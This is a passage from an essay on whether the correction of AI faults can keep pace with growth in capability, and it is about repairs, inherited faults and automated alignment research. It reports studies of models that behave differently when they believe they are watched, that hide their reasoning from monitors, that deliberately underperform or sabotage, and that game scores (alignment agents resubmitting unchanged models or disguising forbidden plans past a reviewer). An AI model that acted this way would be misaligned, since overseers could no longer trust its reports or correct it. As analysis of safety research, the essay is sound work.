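Other results are less worrying. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues found that a model's ability to recognise a test varies independently of its ability to act on that recognition. These findings seem to conflict with the 2025 study, in which edits to the reasoning changed the rate of covert action. Perhaps awareness of being tested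 changes behaviour mainly when a model is already inclined to do something its developers would punish.

In a September change to GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI tries to distinguish "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Both measures count only what the model writes down.

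### An invented example

To illustrate how repeated repair affects hidden faults, suppose a model has 100 faults, 90 that tests and users readily reveal and ten that they rarely reveal. Suppose also that each release cycle removes 80% of the visible faults and 10% of the hidden ones.

| Cycles completed | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Total | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
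| 1 | 18 | 9 | 27 | 33% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 91% |

An optimist would say that retraining worked. At ten weeks per cycle, the developer removed 92 of 100 faults in about seven months. Even the number of hidden faults fell, and nothing got worse. If the hidden faults are about as harmful as the visible ones, the model is far safer than it was, and the developer should keep retraining it.

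A pessimist would say that almost all the remaining faults are hidden from the developer. Visible faults, which the developer measures, have fallen by more than 99%, but hidden faults have fallen by only 27%. A company that relies on its measurements will trust the model too much and may give it more important work, like the executive with the dashboard in Wentworth's essay. The pessimist also expects hidden faults to be worse on average, since a fault the model conceals is more likely to matter than one it shows openly.

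They agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how harmful a typical hidden fault is and whether the developer will become overconfident. On either view, the developer should put more effort into finding hidden faults. Removing 95% of the visible faults per cycle instead of 80% would lower the total after three cycles from 8.0 to only 7.3. Removing 50% of the hidden ones instead of 10% would lower it to about 2.

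The example is optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out new faults. If each new model adds 20 faults, 18 of them visible and two hidden, the visible faults eventually level off at four or five, while the hidden ones slowly rise from 10 to about 18. The example also assumes that faults never change between hidden and visible. In practice, a better monitor can expose hidden faults, and a repair can hide a visible fault instead of removing it.

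### Repairs that hide a fault

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this last possibility in the laboratory. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, can start to behave badly in general, praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Other researchers had proposed several repairs, including mixing good examples into the training and adding a round of good training afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that these work on the standard test questions, then made the questions look a little more like the bad training data.

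In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user claimed to be bored on a fishing trip.

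The effect was stronger with code. GPT-4o trained on data that was 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format. The researchers also imitated a developer repairing a faulty model by training on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The repaired models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question contained a cue from the code.

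These experiments are small and artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues still think the repairs are worth making because they remove bad behaviour in ordinary use and reduce it even when the cues are present. But a developer who finds a fault, adds good examples and tests again with similar questions would see the same reassuring result. Some repairs also reduce one fault but worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a model to agree with itself reduced several brittle faults, such as exploiting loopholes in task scoring, but increased flattery, which was a more stable part of the model's behaviour.

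In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Binkytė and colleagues argue that the problem lies in training by reward itself. A reward can express "do not do X" only as a penalty for doing X, they argue, and training applies the penalty only when someone notices. So training can't favour a model that never does X over one that does X only where nobody would catch it. On their view, we should expect this method to produce models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. They add that no behavioural test could rule this out, because it would have to observe how the model behaves when unobserved.

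The argument about rewards is hard to fault, but it doesn't settle what a model will learn. When two behaviors earn the same reward, which one the model learns depends on what it was like beforehand and which behavior is easier to learn. Always obeying a rule may well be easier to learn than obeying it only when observed.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues tested nearly this question in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026). They gave Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download, traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce. These were a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end and to act on probabilities instead of worst cases, and knowledge of how monitoring works. The training never showed the model behaving differently when observed.

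They then rewarded the model for doing its work and obeying company rules in three settings. In one, it was a sales agent whose company required it to push the paid plan on every customer, although the free plan suited them better. A file on the computer showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. The researchers gave rewards only in monitored sessions, so a model that always obeyed would earn as much as one that obeyed only under monitoring.

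Before the reward training, the model obeyed 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when unmonitored, and afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. The model's reasoning showed a motive. In one example from before the reward training, it noted that a reviewer was watching and reasoned that future visitors would lose its help if the company withdrew it. The researchers gave the same reward training to a control version of Kimi that lacked the implanted traits. It showed no gap in two of the three settings, and in the third it showed a smaller problem that came from following the policy and not from reasoning about monitors.

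So the reward training amplified an existing double standard and mostly didn't create one where there was none. This supports Baum's point that a reward cannot distinguish between the two policies, but it also gives an optimist some reason to think that a model with good habits will keep them. However, the researchers worded the tasks to bring out as much reasoning about oversight as possible. The effect recurred fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron models. The behaviour didn't extend to an independent test of self-preservation. The fault is also unusually mild, because the model gave customers better advice when nobody was watching.

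A developer could try to close this gap by also rewarding good behaviour in sessions that look unmonitored. This works only if the model mistakes those sessions for unmonitored ones, which becomes harder to arrange as models get better at recognising evaluations.

Examining a model before its training has finished may be more promising, because faults hidden in the finished model may be visible earlier. Apollo Research reported in 2026 that scheming-related behaviour can increase during training and then disappear from view if the model stops writing out the relevant reasoning or learns to word it innocently. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators inside the companies test intermediate versions of a model and look at the training data behind any increase.

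### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers' most useful way to expose hidden faults has been to read models' written reasoning. To keep this method working, companies try to prevent automated graders, the models that score other models' work during training, from seeing the reasoning. The OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* describes experiments in which a little training against suspicious reasoning improved behaviour, but a lot of it produced models that still cheated and hid their intentions.

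Companies have failed to keep the rule. In 2026, OpenAI built a system to search its past training runs for violations and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models. Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the reasoning of its Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models to the reward process. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, that error went unnoticed for a long time, and a smaller one had affected Opus 4.6 before it.

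OpenAI investigated whether its own lapse had done damage. The graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and a measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed about the same through the affected training. OpenAI concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer who saw an early draft mostly agrees and thinks the evidence removes about 80% of the concern.

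The remaining concern is about rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked down only those attempts. OpenAI's checks would probably not detect such a small effect, but there is so much training that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%. Even then, the reviewer expects the model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to do serious damage. The main loss would be evidence about what the model wants.

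Keeping graders away from the reasoning also isn't enough. Training on answers can change the reasoning behind them, and models are gaining more control over what they write. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that this model can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide.

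OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The earlier finding makes this result harder to interpret, because if the system that raised the flags relied on the written reasoning, it may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. If it caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, for example, the flags would have halved without any improvement in behaviour. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely in ordinary tasks, where nobody told Astra to hide, and Astra also did better on other alignment tests. But weaker detection could explain part of the apparent improvement, and the number of flags isn't enough to determine how much.

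Changes in design could make faults harder to find. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, a network that runs its data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it produces any text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) quotes specialists who worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expect other companies to extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

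### Faults that pass to the next model

Starting from a new base model may not get rid of any hidden faults that retraining leaves in an old one. Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote, and the new models can pick up faults from that text.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through training data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the results. When asked about animals, the student often turns out to love cats too. Filtering the data doesn't reliably prevent this, since the lists of numbers contain no mention of cats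 to filter out.

The effect has limits that matter for real releases. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it doesn't appear when the teacher and student come from different starting models, so it should be weaker between one base model and the next than between updates of the same one. However, one team transmitted traits between different kinds of model by using ordinary language instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, because it disappeared when researchers trained all of a model's weights. Other researchers also found the effect reliably only with such methods, but they think this reveals the mechanism.

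Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait fades over ten generations of models. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls and had each write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had it write numbers to train the next copy, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

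After the first step, each generation lost only about a tenth of what remained. This happens to match the invented removal rate for hidden faults, although the researchers were not trying to remove the owl trait. The three lineages are a sample that favours the trait's survival, because the researchers chose two of the starting teachers for producing a lot of usable data, and in a fourth lineage the trait died out.

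When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that accompany each question, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the original teachers on every question. A developer who tested only behaviour, and only in that setting, would have concluded that the trait was gone. Internal measurements found it, but the researchers knew what to look for and had the original teachers for comparison.

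OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an inherited fault in real models. In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins 175% more often. The increase seemed harmless, and OpenAI did not investigate it far. With GPT-5.4 the following March, the mentions became much more common, and OpenAI traced them to an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its goblin mentions. A reward meant to encourage playful language had been scoring answers higher when they mentioned creatures.

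The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks it reused some of the rewarded answers as training data, which made later models more likely to mention goblins. In March it withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which came out in April and mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress these mentions.

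About five months after OpenAI first noticed a trivial and very visible fault, its newest model still had it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability would grow by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin", but a tendency to keep quiet about something leaves no word to search for.

Less readable reasoning may be a case of this. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was among the models whose reasoning graders had accidentally seen. There is no evidence that this made Astra's reasoning less revealing, and ordinary gains in ability could explain the change. But before Astra's release, Redwood Research's reviewer warned that later OpenAI models might inherit unreadable reasoning in this way. The reviewer also thinks future models may be hard to fix when developers train them so heavily on the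 output of earlier, flawed models.

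## Whether automated AI research speeds up capability more than correction

Developers already train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. They also use their models to write code, run experiments and look for bugs, and some plan to automate most of the remaining work. In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test other AI systems with little or no human labour. This could shorten both the time capability takes to double and the time developers need to find and repair a fault. The growth in capability during each repair cycle depends on the ratio of those two times, so automation makes it harder for correction to keep pace if it speeds up capability more than correction.

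Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to collect data on whether automation speeds up capability more than correction, because the existing data are mostly capability benchmarks and don't settle the question. The blogger astrangeattractor, in a post also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, writes that "We don't yet know" whether safety research would keep up. The blogger also worries that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments, which would make correction worse even if it were faster.

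### What the models already do

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

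Claude has improved most at reaching a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model the same task, making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so the same speedup should not be expected in real training.

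Claude is less good at choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. So a researcher who is stuck should probably ask Claude, but a lab that always followed Claude's advice would discard many good decisions.

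In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much research Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

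Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work. Generous ratings could explain part of the 26%, but they are unlikely to fully explain such a large rise in six months.

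OpenAI's account is similar. On 6 September, it announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents write.

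### How much faster capability grows

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence on whether all this activity speeds up progress. The 1.9-fold speedup came from benchmark scores alone. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that estimate is very uncertain.

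Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, writing that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two claims are closer than they look, because METR compares the current pace with an earlier one, while Anthropic compares it with what the current pace would be without AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would still have risen to about 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore be making research about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). But METR also read a private version of the August report and thinks the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

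METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as Anthropic automates more of the research. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder McCandlish as saying that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

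Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that nothing had changed except for one jump at Mythos. The scores of the unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't check them. He also notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Todd had similarly concluded in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Careful people underestimated the effect, which is a reason to distrust other low estimates from early 2026.

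Employees' own estimates are much higher. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these quick Slack polls very weak evidence. People probably do exaggerate, but the gap between 12 and 2 has another cause. The parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the rest, the whole would go only about twice as fast. Anthropic has already met this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

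Better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, but each round may add less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. This is compatible with METR's findings, because a loop that fades can still double the pace before it levels off. Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, although he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times during the study.

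Most forecasts put full automation later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others mentions tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also wrote that month about the growing dangers of this acceleration.

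MacAskill estimates that AI would make three to five years' worth of progress in the year after full automation. If capability doubles every four months before automation, it would then double every 24 to 41 days. If a developer still took four months to repair a fault, capability would grow by a factor of 8 to 32 in that time.

### Models that repair other models

A developer with automated researchers would presumably take less than four months. The strongest evidence for faster correction comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small models with public weights. The faults included flattery, deception, invented facts, power seeking, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts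 designed to get around a model's safety training.

For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research, then five more worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write a short paper about it before it had any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and code, so they built on whatever had worked.

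The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero. Combining benchmarks this way makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one badly designed test. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also discarded any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

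For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the faults when tested with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour. But the agents did not eliminate the faults. In two comparisons that used flattery to test which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

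Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the people earned $150.

The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their ideas repeatedly, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of the advantage is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. On this kind of problem, the experienced researchers had little to add once someone had defined the fault and built the benchmarks.

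Another experiment was closer to a real release cycle. Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had the full programme, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, and the researchers rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested.

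Sixty hours is a small part of a ten-week release cycle. If the result holds up, a developer could make and test this kind of repair in days. But the score covers only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce, so it doesn't measure how aligned the model was overall. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which models often go through before release.

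A second monitor read all 1,601 of the agents' attempts afterwards, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case chance gave it a higher score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for the fault it was meant to correct, and none became a reported method. But Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring or hide its failures. A developer who relies on such agents would need a separate, reliable way to correct the agents themselves.

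### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, reports less encouraging results. They gave agents running on the same model, Opus 4.8, research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the authors may have been hard to please. Still, the results differ sharply from those of Chen and colleagues' agents, and the most likely explanation is that Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score to raise.

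An experiment that Anthropic published in April falls between the two. AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is an open question in AI safety, and developers will need similar supervision as models improve. The score was how much of the stronger model's ability survived when it learned from the weaker one. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the possible gain in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

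Agents can do impressive alignment research when they have a number to improve. Much of the most important work lacks one, including the search for faults that nobody has thought of or that appear only when nobody is watching. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgement may not notice the agents' errors. A developer would then have more alignment research but no good way to tell which of it was right.

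Byrnes makes a more fundamental objection, that an AI able to do alignment research on its own would already be dangerous. No program exists to check the answers in such research, so the AI would need the full combination of abilities that he expects to take its behaviour beyond anything its developers tested. On his view, developers would have to solve alignment before they could trust the AI to solve it for them.

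Chen and colleagues' results do not refute this, because their agents were in much the same position as AlphaZero, with a scoring program in place of the rules of chess. But Byrnes's objection is weaker against partial automation. People could judge the ideas while AI does the engineering, which was most of the work in all of these experiments. This wouldn't solve alignment for a system that thinks for itself, but it could still make the correction of existing models much faster. The danger is that people gradually stop judging the ideas, because they can't keep up and the agents' record looks good.

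Developers might also find ways to score some of the unscored work. For example, a researcher could plant a hidden fault in a model, as in the studies of implanted traits, and reward agents that find it. The agents might then learn to find planted faults and miss natural ones, which may look different. Even so, this practice would be better than none.

Chen and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal of training a model to predict which faults the next generation will have. Researchers could train it on past releases by hiding what happened with each model and asking for a prediction from what they knew beforehand. This would automate some of the foresight that distinguishes developers from natural selection. But there are only a few generations of models to learn from, and the pessimists worry mainly about a fault with no precedent in any of them.

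In the June report, Anthropic describes a future in which AI systems build their own successors, and is unsure how this would end. It writes that the models might discover alignment methods nobody has thought of, or be wise enough to halt development. It also writes that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound from one generation to the next and become "more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. Sonnet 5's repair of Opus 4.8 is an early version of this arrangement, and Sonnet 5 could easily miss a fault that both models share.

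### The parts that stay slow

Even good automated researchers can't shorten every step of the release cycle. Developers have to observe a model long enough to see its faults and decide which of its behaviors are faults.

More computing power solves part of the observation problem, because a developer can find a rare fault quickly by running many copies of a model. About 30,000 AI agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any moment, according to Raj. A fault that shows up on average once in 30,000 days of an agent's work would appear there about once a day.

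Copies are much less useful for finding a slow fault. If an agent starts to ignore its instructions only after two weeks of continuous work, a thousand copies will also take two weeks, unless the developer can run them faster. OpenAI saw a mild form of this when its models forgot instructions over long runs. Harm that depends on people takes even longer to appear. Running more copies for a week won't show how a year of flattering conversations affects someone's marriage or judgement. A developer can simulate the user, but the simulation contains only what someone already believes about how people respond.

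Chen and colleagues share this concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took half an hour of training, while harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days and need many long runs to measure. They think alignment research may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get, though they don't expect it to stop. They suggest training models to predict the outcomes of experiments so researchers can skip the unpromising ones.

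Correction is also delayed while people decide what counts as a fault. With both the flattering GPT-4o and ChatGPT's goblins, OpenAI had seen the behaviour, or at least had warnings of it, before it decided to act. A model could have flagged the behaviour sooner, but someone still has to decide where friendliness ends and flattery begins. People can write down such decisions in advance for models to apply quickly. This works for familiar cases, but less well for the unfamiliar ones that new abilities bring.

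Anthropic's monitoring illustrates how little human judgement is available. An automated monitor checks every action its agents take before they carry it out. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious to people, according to Mint. People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged records. This may be a sensible use of their time, and it allows Anthropic to watch far more activity than any human team could. But correction now depends on a model choosing the right 50, and if it consistently misses some type of fault, people won't be asked to review it.

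### An example of partly automated correction

A hypothetical example shows how much the slow parts of a repair matter. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to repair a fault and capability also doubles every 120 days, so growth per cycle is 2. Of the 120 days, 90 go to work that AI can do ten times as fast, such as searching records, writing tests and trying out training methods. The other 30 go to watching the model and deciding what to do, which AI cannot speed up. Automation cuts the 90 days to 9, so the whole repair takes 39 days.

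| Situation | Correction lag | Capability doubling time | Growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 120 days | 120 days | 2 |
| AI speeds up correction only | 39 days | 120 days | 1.25 |
| AI also speeds up capability fourfold | 39 days | 30 days | 2.5 |
| AI also speeds up capability tenfold | 39 days | 12 days | 9.5 |

If AI speeds up only correction, the developer ends up much safer than before. If capability grows four times as fast, the developer is slightly worse off, even though repairs take a third of the time they used to. In the last row, AI makes capability research and three-quarters of the correction work ten times as fast. The newest models are still almost ten times as capable by the time a repair arrives, because the developer spends most of the 39 days waiting.

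The developer breaks even when capability speeds up by the same factor as correction, which is 120 divided by 39, or about 3.1. Even if AI did its share of the correction instantly, the lag would still be 30 days, so correction could become at most four times as fast. MacAskill forecasts three to five years' progress in one year, a range that includes both figures. At three times the old pace, capability would grow by a factor of just under 2 per correction cycle, and at five times by about 3.1. With these numbers, determining whether automation had made correction safer or more dangerous would require a much better forecast than anyone has.

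In this example, if capability doubles every 12 days, making the automated work instant would cut growth per cycle from 9.5-fold to 5.7-fold, while halving the 30 days of watching and deciding would cut it to 4-fold. A developer may therefore gain more from hiring more people to review incidents, or from agreeing beforehand on what should trigger a repair, than from faster agents.

I chose the split between 90 and 30 days for simplicity, but real faults vary a lot. When users complain about a visible fault, the part that can't be automated may last a day or two. For a fault like the one in leaded petrol, it could last decades, and automating everything else would make almost no difference.

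### Capability research also has to wait

The last row of the table assumes that AI can speed up all of capability research tenfold, which probably biases the comparison against correction. Capability research also has slow parts. A large training run takes weeks, and the chips for it depend on factories and power supplies that software cannot speed up. Some abilities need data from the real world, such as the results of laboratory experiments or the outcomes of business plans.

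Suppose that 30 of the 120 days in which capability doubles are also fixed, and AI does the rest ten times as fast. The doubling time then falls to 39 days, the same as the correction lag, and growth per cycle stays at 2. If 60 days are fixed, the doubling time falls only to 66 days and growth per cycle drops to about 1.5, so automation favours correction. The disagreement is therefore about whether capability research or correction research has the larger fixed share, and there is evidence on both sides.

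OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also says computing power may become a more important limit as others disappear. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so AI agents may not account for the whole increase. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more ideas than it can pursue. Both companies seem to face limits that faster coding doesn't remove.

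A shortage of computing power could help correction keep pace with capability, because repairs can require little of it. Chen and colleagues' agents trained each small model on one chip for half an hour, whereas a leading developer needs a very large number of chips to train a new base model. If chips limit capability research and ideas limit correction, agents that produce ideas will speed up correction more. Harder faults that appear only in long runs would weaken this advantage, since each experiment would need more computing power.

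But capability researchers can often make progress without waiting for anyone outside the company. They can tell within hours whether a change made training faster or raised a benchmark score, and AI is already best at work that can be checked this quickly. METR did not find a serious bottleneck, which is consistent with this. Capability may be growing more slowly in work that is harder to check, but developers will also correct easily checked faults fastest, so the other faults may last longer.

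How companies divide their resources also matters. According to Raj, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that safety research often needs more human time than computing power, but by these estimates the large majority of AI-driven work was still on something other than safety.

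At the present rate of acceleration, correction could plausibly keep up. If capability grows twice as fast as before, the developer in the example would have to cut its correction lag from 120 days to 60 to keep pace, and partial automation would cut it to 39. No company publishes its correction lags, so it is unknown whether any has made such a cut since October 2025. OpenAI, which knows more about its own lags than anyone else, wrote in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

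## Whether developers can slow capability until correction catches up

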